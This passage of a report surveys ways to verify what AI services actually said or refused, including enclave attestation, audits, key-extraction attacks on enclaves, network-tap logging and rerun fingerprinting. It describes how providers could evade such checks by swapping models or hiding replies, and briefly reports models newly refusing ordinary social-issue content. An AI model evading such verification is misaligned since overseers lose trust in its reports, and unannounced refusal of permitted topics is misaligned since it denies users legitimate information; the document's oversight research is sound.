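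The third is whoever has physical access to the machine. In a cloud data centre, the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the software that controls it. In its design, AMD assumes that this company might attack the enclave through software, but trusts it not to tamper with the running machine.

The measurements may also leave out the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave starts a general-purpose program, which then loads the weights. Two servers could therefore report identical measurements while one ran an expensive model and the other a cheap one. To identify the model, the program also has to hash the weights and include that hash in what the chip signs.

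### A test that hides the questions and the weights

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on such hardware to let an auditor test a private model without either side having to trust the other. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train its model on them, or the auditor could receive the model's weights and leak them.

In their system, both sides check the enclave's attestation and then encrypt their secrets for it. The auditor sends the test program and the questions, and the developer sends the weights. The enclave runs the test, publishes a single score in a transparency log and shuts down. The signature ties the score to hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions.

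The paper's pseudocode differs from its text on this point. The signing step in the pseudocode covers the hashes but not the score, which the enclave publishes separately. This is probably a mistake, but in a system built that way, anyone could attach a false score to a genuine signature.

A user can then put her own question to the audited model in another enclave. The enclave checks that the weights have the right hash and signs a record of the model's hash, her question, the reply and the audit score. She can later show this record to a regulator. If she had asked q on 3 March, she would have evidence of the refusal independent of the developer's logs.

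The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (news articles to summarize), and ToxicChat (messages from real users, some trying to get around a model's safeguards). Nitro Enclaves run on ordinary processors, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a graphics chip.

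| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on the graphics chip, and a 100-token reply took nearly a minute. Most of the cost gap comes from using ordinary processors. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, though it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version built on graphics chips with their own enclaves could cost as little as five times the normal price.

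Because large models may not fit in an enclave, a developer can have the audit run on a compressed copy while customers use the full model. An enclave signs a statement that the copy came from the full model, and customers' records show the copy's score. In one experiment, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, although other settings also differed. A compressed copy might refuse different questions from the original, so an audited refusal rate might not apply to the model customers use.

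Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for the developer to report results selectively, because it can't run the test without the auditor. If the developer tested 20 versions of a model and published only the best score, the auditor would know about all 20 runs, though the public would learn of them only if the auditor disclosed them or they were visible in the log.

### Services built to protect users' data

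Google and Apple run AI services that use attestation, and Anthropic has worked on a design for one. All three aim to keep users' conversations private, and Anthropic also wants to protect its model weights from theft.

| | Who checks the measurements | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Private AI Compute | The user's device checks the first server, and Google's servers check each other | Hashes of the server programs and a summary of an outside audit |
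| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device, which accepts only software Apple has approved | The programs themselves, with tools for researchers |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design | A key server, which releases decryption keys only to approved software | Potentially the source code |

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that its servers compare measurements with reference values kept inside Google. At the November 2025 launch, outsiders could see hashes of the programs in a public ledger but could not inspect the attestation evidence. Google said it planned to let experts inspect it in a later release.

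Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own hardware. In 2026 it began extending the service to Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple still controls the software there, but Google owns the buildings. That separation would also help outsiders, because a company that wanted to fake a statement by tampering with a machine would first need another company to let it into the building.

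Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a small trusted program would decrypt the data and pass it to the chips that run the model. The paper calls this design "just a sketch". Anthropic is exploring whether other organisations could check that program and run their own key servers, so that Anthropic would not be alone in deciding whether to trust a machine.

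Some of these privacy measures would also help evaluators. Google routes requests through relays run by other companies and separates users' identities from their questions. If this works, Google can't recognise an evaluator's questions and send them to a better-behaved model.

But the services avoid keeping the records that outsiders would need. Google discards a user's data when the session ends, and Apple's service is designed to retain nothing. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says one benefit is that nobody can obtain users' questions by subpoena. If ChatGPT had worked this way, OpenAI would have had no logs to give The New York Times.

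A user's own copy of the conversation doesn't solve this, even though the connection was encrypted, because both sides normally share the same secret key for the messages. The user can tell that a reply came from the server because she didn't write it herself, but she can't prove this to a court, since she could have used the key to forge it.

The services would have to change to produce transcripts that outsiders could verify. The enclave would need to sign each question and reply, along with hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the settings. Outsiders would need the attestation evidence and enough information about the software to interpret that evidence. In Anthropic's design, a separate server turns the user's text into tokens before it reaches the model, so this server would need attestation too.

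None of this requires the company to keep the conversation. The user could store the signed transcript, and the service could publish only a cryptographic commitment to it in a transparency log.

### Attacks on the signing keys

All of this depends on keeping the chip's private key secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract such keys. It came weeks after two other attacks on enclaves and used equipment costing less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker needs control of the machine's operating system and physical access to its memory, where patterns in the encrypted data reveal the secrets.

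In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign any statement. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software without any protection, and extracted secret keys from an enclave on AMD's newer chips. A company with a stolen attestation key could sign a made-up refusal as the output of an audited model.

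Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside what their enclaves are meant to stop, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Intel has said an update can't correct the memory encryption in its current chips. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) likewise concludes that a real fix requires hardware changes, but adds that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack.

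That reply is reasonable for a bank that worries about a stranger reading its data in a cloud provider's guarded data centre. It is much weaker when the outsider distrusts the company that owns the data centre, because the guards work for that company. Attestation is therefore more convincing when a developer rents its machines from someone with no stake in the result.

Users of enclaves have started to check where a machine is as well as what it is running. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that accept only machines in known cloud data centres, or only specific processors on an approved list. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware that runs its service in Google's data centres. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for the components that could leak users' data, so a key stolen from one vendor's chip should not be enough to fake it.

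These precautions don't help against attackers who need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed in May that someone who controls a server's software can extract the root secret from the first generation of AMD chips to have this type of enclave, then forge statements for any firmware version, including the latest. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and issued a security notice. Outsiders can refuse statements from that generation of chips, but they can't rule out similar flaws in newer ones.

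The published attacks on Intel and AMD chips don't show that Amazon's system, which Schnabl and colleagues used, is vulnerable. But Amazon both supplies that hardware and runs the data centres, so users have to trust one company for both. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware, so that people can choose which vendor's signature to trust. That would put the questions and weights in several enclaves, though, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

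### The second copy

Suppose a developer makes all the changes described above and publishes a signed record that its model refused q. If nobody has stolen the signing key and the software works as reviewers believe, the record shows that the words came from the enclave and identifies the model, the system prompt and the settings. Reviewers would know about any filter inside the enclave because it would be part of the measured software, but they could tell whether the filter or the model had produced this refusal only if the record included that information. Even with attestation, a refusal has no content that readers could check.

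The record also doesn't show how many times the developer asked. The enclave could number its replies, so that anyone who saw reply 17 could ask for the 16 before it. But the developer could hide earlier replies by restarting the enclave to begin a new count, unless a log outside the developer's control recorded every start.

Even a perfect count covers only replies made inside the enclave. The developer has the weights and can also run the model on an ordinary server, where nothing signs or numbers the replies. It could try different wordings there until the model refused one, then submit only that wording to the enclave. The published record would be genuine and would correctly show the refusal as the only reply.

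The developer couldn't do this if the weights worked only inside approved enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that the most dangerous models could be trained inside an enclave, so that even the owner never has an unencrypted copy. If an independent organisation then held the only key, its records would show every machine that had received the model. The white paper leaves the design of such training to others. A developer that trained its model in the usual way can promise that it has deleted every other copy, but outsiders would need another way to check, such as recording all traffic in its data centres.

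## Recording all traffic and recomputing a sample

A record of everything entering and leaving a data centre would include a model's replies whether or not the model ran in an enclave. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how such a record might work. Cankaya is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He wrote the paper for rival governments that want to agree on limits to AI but don't trust each other. The government whose data centres are under inspection is the holder, and the other is the outsider. A regulator could in principle use the same arrangement with a company.

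### Who holds what

The design relies on *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. It works in five steps:

1. A question reaches a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the reply leaves the same way. The tap hashes everything that passes, without knowing where one message ends and the next begins.
2. The tap sends the hashes out through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the holder and the outsider receive the same stream. Both store the hashes and record when they arrived.
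3. The holder keeps the traffic itself and writes a *manifest*, a list of what each stretch of it was, such as the reply to a particular request.
4. Later, the outsider picks some of the hashes at random. The holder must feed the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. Machines in that room check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model on the question and compare the result with the recorded reply. They can also check whether the reply broke the agreed rules.

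Neither side has to trust the other's machines. The room contains at least three machines: one trusted by the holder, one by the outsider and one by a third party. No result leaves the room unless the machines agree, and if there is no problem, the outsider may learn only which hashes passed. Cankaya doesn't want a single machine that both sides trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build one and, he writes, never got beyond extremely simple chips. The two sides jointly inspect only parts that contain no computer logic, such as the glass splitters.

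The machines also need a record of which model the holder was supposed to be running. Cankaya gives the example of a treaty rule that would require developers to give at least one independent body a commitment to every version of a model. The machines could then check that the weights used in the rerun match that commitment.

If the holder can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different reply, the holder may have declared the wrong settings, the equipment may be faulty, or the recorded reply may not be what the holder claimed. A refusal written by a separate filter would also cause a mismatch, unless the manifest attributed it to the filter.

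### Scoring a rerun that doesn't match exactly

Rounding can also make an honest rerun give a different reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, November 2025) measures how far a recorded reply departs from the rerun and checks whether rounding could explain the difference.

Their method first removes the deliberate randomness. To choose a token, a model gives every candidate a score. Common serving software then adds random noise to each score, scaled by the temperature, and picks the highest total. A number called the *seed* determines the noise, so an outsider who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. Suppose the reply so far is "I" and the outsider's rerun gives these totals:

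| Next word | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 4.10 | 0.30 | 4.40 |
| can | 3.60 | 0.78 | 4.38 |
| won't | 2.00 | 1.10 | 3.10 |

The rerun picks "can't". If the recorded word is also "can't", the difference is 0. If it is "can", the difference is 4.40 − 4.38 = 0.02, and rounding could easily have reversed the order. If it is "won't", the difference is 1.30, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The method caps each difference at a set maximum, averages the results over many tokens, and compares that average with those from honest runs on various machines.

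The outsider gives the model the question and the whole recorded reply at once, and the model scores each token given the recorded tokens before it. A mismatch at one token therefore doesn't cause mismatches at later ones. Checking a reply this way also typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it did.

Karvonen and colleagues say that over 98% of tokens match exactly when the seed is fixed. That holds for most of their honest set-ups, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three open models they tested, the match rate fell to 97% on a different type of chip and 95% with different serving software. The match rate is also a poor test by itself, because 93% of tokens still matched when they compressed that model's weights to 4 bits.

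The sizes of the differences are more informative. The table shows how well they separated altered versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest ones. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered version scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Change | 10 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
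| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.71 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored context compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The method therefore detects compressed weights within a few hundred tokens but largely misses the small temperature change. When the outsider used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change.

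One weakness of the check is that the honest runs with different serving software had an average difference of 0.06 for this model, slightly worse than the 0.05 for the version with compressed weights. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main comparison for this model, arguing that users have to decide how much variation to accept. That is fair, but it means the two sides must agree on acceptable software before the check begins.

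A short refusal is also about ten tokens long, and at that length the test often can't tell compressed weights from the originals. The test is better at establishing that a service usually ran the right model than at confirming a single reply. The experiments covered changes to models and settings, not refusals typed in by an employee.

They also tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which requires no seed. Two services closely matched what they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of those used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. The method can therefore detect an undisclosed instruction, but it can't distinguish one from a degraded model without further investigation.

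Any rerun requires the weights, so for a closed model outsiders need something like Cankaya's sealed room.

### Making the rerun exact

An exact rerun would let outsiders check even a ten-token refusal. Another of Cankaya's papers, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), argues that exact reruns are possible on Nvidia hardware without slowing the service. The holder has to avoid certain operations whose order varies from run to run, and record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and the number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes while the service is running. Outsiders can then reproduce the rounding on different hardware.

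Cankaya describes his software for doing this as an unoptimised proof of concept and has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks extra training instead of replies. It also reports exact reruns for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only on matching chips and software.

If the recomputation can't be exact, the outsider has to accept some error, and the amount depends on the number format. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) compares a model's recorded internal values with recomputed ones. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, the errors were too large for a firm guarantee. In a 32-bit format, they were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

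### Fingerprints and committed scores

A model's internal values reveal more than its words, because two versions of a model can choose the same word while calculating different numbers. Storing these values directly is difficult because they take up 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 1,000-token reply needs about 8 kilobytes.

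With TOPLOC, the service records the largest values from the model's last internal layer and their positions, and an outsider with the weights reruns the text and compares the values. In the paper's own tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC misses small changes such as compression because it uses the same pass threshold for every model. Their alternative fingerprint needs 25% to 75% less data and detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, which makes it usable on a short refusal.

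They also note that a match on either kind of fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that it chose the words. Outsiders checking a disputed refusal would therefore still need the seed and the word-by-word comparison.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to closed models. The company first publishes a commitment to its full-precision model. With every reply, it returns a commitment to the scores behind the model's choices. An auditor sends questions that look like any customer's and identifies itself only after the replies arrive. The company must then prove, without revealing the weights, how far the committed scores are from those the full-precision model would have given. It could do this with a zero-knowledge proof, but the prototype used an enclave.

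Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Auditing a request took 400 to 900 times as long as processing it normally, which is practical only because audits are rare. An audit caught at least 40% of replies from a smaller substitute model but sometimes as few as 1.3% of those from a compressed model.

### How many replies to check

Such a low detection rate can still be enough, because a company that cheats to save money has to do it often. Guo and colleagues consider a company that cheats on 10% of requests and an audit that has a 1% chance of detecting cheating when it checks one of those requests. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the company, and 3,000 audits have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

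The same calculation applies to a log. Suppose someone has altered 0.1% of the logged replies, and a rerun recognises every altered reply it is given. A randomly chosen reply is genuine with probability 0.999. All 3,000 replies in a sample are genuine with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one altered reply is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Cankaya gives figures for other sample sizes:

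| Replies checked | Chance of detection if 1% are altered | If 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

A sample of 3,000 replies works about as well for a log of a billion replies as for a log of a million, but 0.1% of a large log is a lot of replies. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of those is about 17 million. If someone altered only 1,000 of that day's replies, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of including any of them. Random checks are therefore good at detecting widespread cheating but almost useless for finding one false refusal. An outsider who cares about the reply of 3 March should challenge that reply directly, using the manifest to help find it.

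Auditors also have to allow for false alarms, so Guo and colleagues would accuse a company only after at least four suspicious results in 3,000 audits. Even with a detection rate of 1%, they estimate at least a 30% chance each day of catching a company that cheats on 10% of requests, which makes it very unlikely that the company would go uncaught for a month.

These figures cover only logged replies. Suppose a service gives a million replies, logs 900,000 faithfully and omits the other 100,000. All 3,000 checks will pass, and the outsider can correctly conclude that very few of the logged replies were altered, but she learns nothing about the omitted ones. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that every message is correctly logged. Its scheme pairs a ledger of replies with a ledger of models, and it can check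 only what those ledgers contain.

### A record the holder doesn't control

Cankaya's taps are meant to make that assumption safer. In the refusal log proposed after the Grok scandal, the company writes the entries itself and can delete some before registering them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its own files for the transcripts it gave investigators. A tap gives the outsider a hash of each stretch of traffic before anyone knows which replies will matter. If the holder later deletes an embarrassing reply, it can't produce traffic that matches the hash when challenged. Boundary recording is therefore the strongest of these methods for showing whether a record is complete.

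The taps also record questions from the developer's own staff, if they reach the model through a tapped cable. A company that tried 50 wordings of a question and published only the three refusals would leave a record of all 50.

Counting them would be harder. The outsider holds hashes, which don't reveal what anyone asked, and a random sample of 3,000 from 17 billion requests would have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of including any of the 50. To count them, the machines in the sealed room would have to search all of the period's traffic, but Cankaya's design has them process only a small part of it.

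*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, while taps farther from the chips capture less traffic. Cankaya would place the taps around groups as small as a few hundred chips, where questions and replies cross the boundary as text. These taps would miss any reply that never left the group, but nobody outside the group would have read it.

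### Objections and replies

Cankaya aims for the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Taps are a mature technology, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 of them to record its network traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. The cost for a whole data centre is less certain, because Cankaya's estimate assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the volume of the questions and replies, and he lists the real composition of that traffic as an open question.

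Users' privacy is a more serious problem. Cankaya responds that confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. But the outsider's machine reads real conversations inside the sealed room and also handles the model's weights. He accepts that a leak of even a few bits from that room could matter, and suggests that the room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the outsider's machine unnecessary.

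His answer doesn't deal with retention. The holder has to keep users' conversations, or be able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the outsider may challenge the hashes. OpenAI objected to a similar duty when a court ordered it to save deleted chats, and Google and Apple promise users of their private AI services that their conversations won't be kept. A shorter retention period would protect users better but limit how far back an outsider could check.

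Taps record traffic only where they are installed. Even if the records from every declared data centre contain no answer to a question, they can't establish that the model never answered it, since a copy might have been running at an undeclared site. An April version of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the paper on the tapping device, puts undeclared computing resources outside its scope, so inspectors would have to find such sites by other means.

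A failed check can also be hard to interpret, because a mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the outsider treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if it excuses them all, the holder can cheat with little risk. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but he doesn't give details.

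Nobody has yet used the full system at scale. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. An explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, *If you can't trust then verify*, repeats his warning that many pieces still need extensive work. He doesn't yet know how to install the taps securely or supply them with power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, judging that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. The scheme it describes includes a data centre that both sides have verified, and Cankaya is trying to avoid relying on that kind of shared trust.

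A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* argues that a first system needs only to raise a warning, for instance by classifying the kind of work a data centre is doing, and doesn't have to verify each computation conclusively. That might be enough to reveal a forbidden training run, but it would not show whether a model had refused a particular question.

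## Claims that a system refused, stayed silent or was never asked

Even a complete record of a data centre's traffic may not show why a question went unanswered. If a company reports that its model "gave no answer" to question q on 3 March, any of six things may have happened. Five are *non-answers*, outcomes without a substantive reply. In the sixth, the model gave a substantive reply but the company didn't report it.

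| What happened | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined | Its raw output, and an exact rerun without filters that gives the same refusal | Raw output containing an answer, or a filter log showing that q never reached the model |
| A filter blocked the question or the reply | The filter's log entry for that request | A filter log showing that both passed |
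| An error occurred | A server log of the fault, especially if unrelated requests failed at the same time | The same error returning whenever the question contains a certain passage |
| The reply was blank | Raw output with no visible text, and the recorded reason the model stopped | Raw output containing text |
| Nobody asked q | A complete record of the day's questions | One authentic record of the question |
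| The model replied, but the company didn't report it | The authentic reply | A complete record that doesn't contain it |

The holder has most of this evidence. An outsider who can only ask questions often has to guess what happened, as Reuters found when it tested Grok.

### Telling a refusal from a block

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to make this distinction from outside. They collected 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests for information about political figures, and classed 3.3% as refusals, which they sorted into three groups. An *error refusal* is an error message in place of a reply. A *canned refusal* is the same text in response to several questions. Any other refusal is a *generated refusal*, which a second AI model identified by comparing the reply with the person's Wikipedia page. Noels and colleagues assume that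 filters cause error and canned refusals, and that generated refusals come from the model's training.

Repeated wording in refusals doesn't prove that a filter intervened, because a model can learn a stock phrase in training. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 replies in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, and 72% of them were identical. Two of Meta's Llama models also had a standard refusal that they rarely varied.

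A better test is to ask the same model with the filter on and off. Google lets programmers turn off most of the filters on its Gemini models, and Noels and colleagues collected replies with the filters on and off. But they used a different version of Gemini for each setting, so they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the filters or the model.

Error codes can also be misleading. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a game in which models received up to 1,024 Wikipedia abstracts at once. Two services hosted in China rejected some of these prompts with error 400, a code that servers also use for badly formed requests. The error messages labeled the prompt sensitive or high-risk but didn't identify the offending passage. Software that recorded only the code would have counted these blocks as technical faults.

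For one of the services, Moonshot, the researchers found the passages that triggered the block by repeatedly splitting the documents in half and testing the parts, which took 105 requests. The filter was inconsistent and refused seven of eight full-size games, so they accepted a block after one refusal but accepted a pass only after three in a row.

A model can also answer a question but leave out something important. Noels and colleagues look for such omissions by comparing models. If most models mention the accusations of genocide against Stalin and one doesn't, they count that as an omission. This method can't detect an omission that most of the models share.

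### Why one transcript can outweigh a million

Suppose a company says its model has never explained how to pick a certain lock. One authentic transcript of the explanation would disprove the claim, but even a million transcripts without it wouldn't prove the claim, because it covers every reply the model has given and the explanation could be in one that nobody collected.

An outsider needs only one authentic record to confirm that the model refused q at least once on 3 March, but she needs all the authentic records from that day to confirm that it refused q every time.

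The company can make its claim provable by narrowing it. If it says that none of the 4,000 replies in a certain file explains the lock, anyone can read the file and check. But the outsider then has to ask whether the company left any replies out of the file.

Whoever denies that a system said something bears a heavier burden than whoever claims it did. In court, the side making the claim may also be able to withhold prompts that failed to produce the output, as the authors suing OpenAI did in the Tremblay case.

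### How the internet proves that a name doesn't exist

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as www.example.com into numerical addresses, has a similar problem. When someone looks up a name that doesn't exist, a server has to return a reply saying that. An attacker could forge this reply to make a real website appear not to exist. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, prevents this with signed denials, as *Authenticated Denial in DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains.

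A domain's owner can't sign a denial for every possible name in advance, because there are far too many. A general statement that "this name doesn't exist" wouldn't work either, because an attacker could copy it and send it in reply to a question about a real name. Instead, the owner sorts the names that do exist and signs a statement of which name follows each one. Suppose a domain has three names:

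```
name                   next name
shop.example           mail.shop.example
mail.shop.example      www.shop.example
www.shop.example       shop.example (back to the start)
```

If someone asks for news.shop.example, the server sends the signed statement that www.shop.example comes directly after mail.shop.example. In alphabetical order, "news" falls between "mail" and "www", so it can't be on the list. The user's software checks the signature and the order. An attacker can't use the same statement to hide www.shop.example, because the statement names it. (The server usually sends a second statement as well, to rule out a catch-all entry that would match any name.)

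This works because a name exists in the domain only if the owner has put it on the list, so the list can't be missing a name that exists. The signatures also expire, so each statement covers a limited period and doesn't show whether news.shop.example existed last year.

But each denial reveals two real names, so a stranger can collect the whole list by asking for one missing name after another. *DNS Security (DNSSEC) Hashed Authenticated Denial of Existence* (Laurie, Sisson and colleagues, 2008) describes a variant that sorts hashes of the names instead. *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson) describes a newer technique in which the server signs each denial on demand. The server claims that the requested name exists but has no data of the kind requested, which keeps the other names private. The user then relies on a statement that the server writes for each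 question, instead of one that the owner fixed in advance.

### What an AI company would need

An AI company could hash every question in its log for 3 March, sort the hashes and sign each neighbouring pair. If the hash of a question q fell between the two hashes in a signed pair, an outsider would know that q was not in the log, without reading anyone else's question. This would rule out only the exact wording of q.

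But a conversation takes place whether or not the company logs it, whereas a domain name exists only because its owner listed it. The signed pairs would prove that the log doesn't contain q, not that nobody asked it. To prove that, the company would have to show that the log itself is complete. It could do so in several ways:

- **Unbroken sequence numbers.** Each question gets the next number as it arrives, so a log that jumps from 16 to 18 is missing an entry. This would also expose the deleted pairs that the refusal log proposed after the Grok scandal can miss. As with an enclave's numbered replies, this fails if the company can restart the count or bypass the counter. It also fails if the company can renumber the entries.
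- **A fixed list of questions.** The company and an outsider agree on 200 questions and on how many times to ask each one, and the company must report every outcome. If it never asked question 57, the gap is obvious. The results don't cover any question outside the list.
- **A record made by someone else.** An intermediary platform or a network tap can record the questions that pass through it.

### What 300 refusals can show

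An outsider who can't get a complete record can still ask the question many times. Suppose she asks it 300 times and never gets an answer. If the chance of an answer on each attempt is p, the chance of 300 non-answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of an answer is about 1%.

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts:

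| Attempts without an answer | 95% upper bound on the chance of an answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 100,000 people asked q, a 1% chance of an answer would produce about 1,000 answers. A single answer in the outsider's 300 attempts would refute the claim that the model never answers q, but it would raise the upper bound on that chance only to about 1.6%.

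The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the service saves its first reply and sends it again, 300 requests are no more informative than one. The Moonshot filter had a milder problem. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* reports that it blocked ten identical requests in a row after letting two with the same prompt through. If the filter's behaviour changes over time, a tester should spread her attempts over several days.

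The bound also applies to only one wording. To cover more, the outsider could draw 300 wordings at random from a large list and ask each once. That would bound the average chance of an answer across the list, but it could easily miss one wording that always works, which someone determined to get an answer will keep looking for. If one wording in 1,000 gets an answer every time, there is a 74% chance that 300 random wordings won't include it.

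The bound also holds only while the model and its filters stay the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. In August 2025, it recorded a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of content related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. If a company replaced its model halfway through 300 attempts, the outsider would have only 150 for each version, and the upper bound for each would be about 2%.

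### When silence gives bad news away

Outsiders can sometimes learn from a company's silence even if they have no records and can't query the model. Economists have studied such inferences since the early 1980s, starting with sellers who know more about a product than their customers do.

Suppose a standard test scores each model from 0 to 100 on how many dangerous requests it refuses. Customers pay more for a model they expect to score well. A company may withhold its score but can't publish a false one, and everyone knows that every company has run the test.

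If every company scoring below 50 kept quiet, and scores were spread evenly, customers would expect a silent company's model to score 25. A company with a 40 would then do better by publishing it. Once all the companies above 25 had published, customers would expect only 12.5 from the rest, and those above 12.5 would publish too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a company scoring 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

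Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller states only that a box contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about anything he hides, so he discloses everything relevant to their decision. Milgrom points out that this works only if buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens when they can't.

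He also considers buyers who have time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that everything he left out is no better than the worst fact he reported. If an AI company published its ten best results from 50 tests, customers who knew about all 50 could draw the same conclusion about the other 40, but customers who thought there had been only ten tests would be misled.

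Unravelling is often incomplete in practice, according to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026). When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier foods tend to use them and makers of less healthy foods often don't. The paper warns that AI companies can likewise select which results to include in *model cards*, the documents that describe a model and its test results.

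### When there may be nothing to report

A company that reports nothing may have no result to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would affect only their company's share price. In the one that became a standard model, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

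Suppose only half the companies have run the refusal test, and outsiders can't tell which. Scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Let T be the score customers expect from a silent company. A tested company will publish a score above T and withhold one below it.

Take 200 companies. The 100 untested ones are all silent, and their models would score 50 on average. Of the 100 tested ones, T have scores below T, and these average T/2. The average for all the silent companies must equal T:

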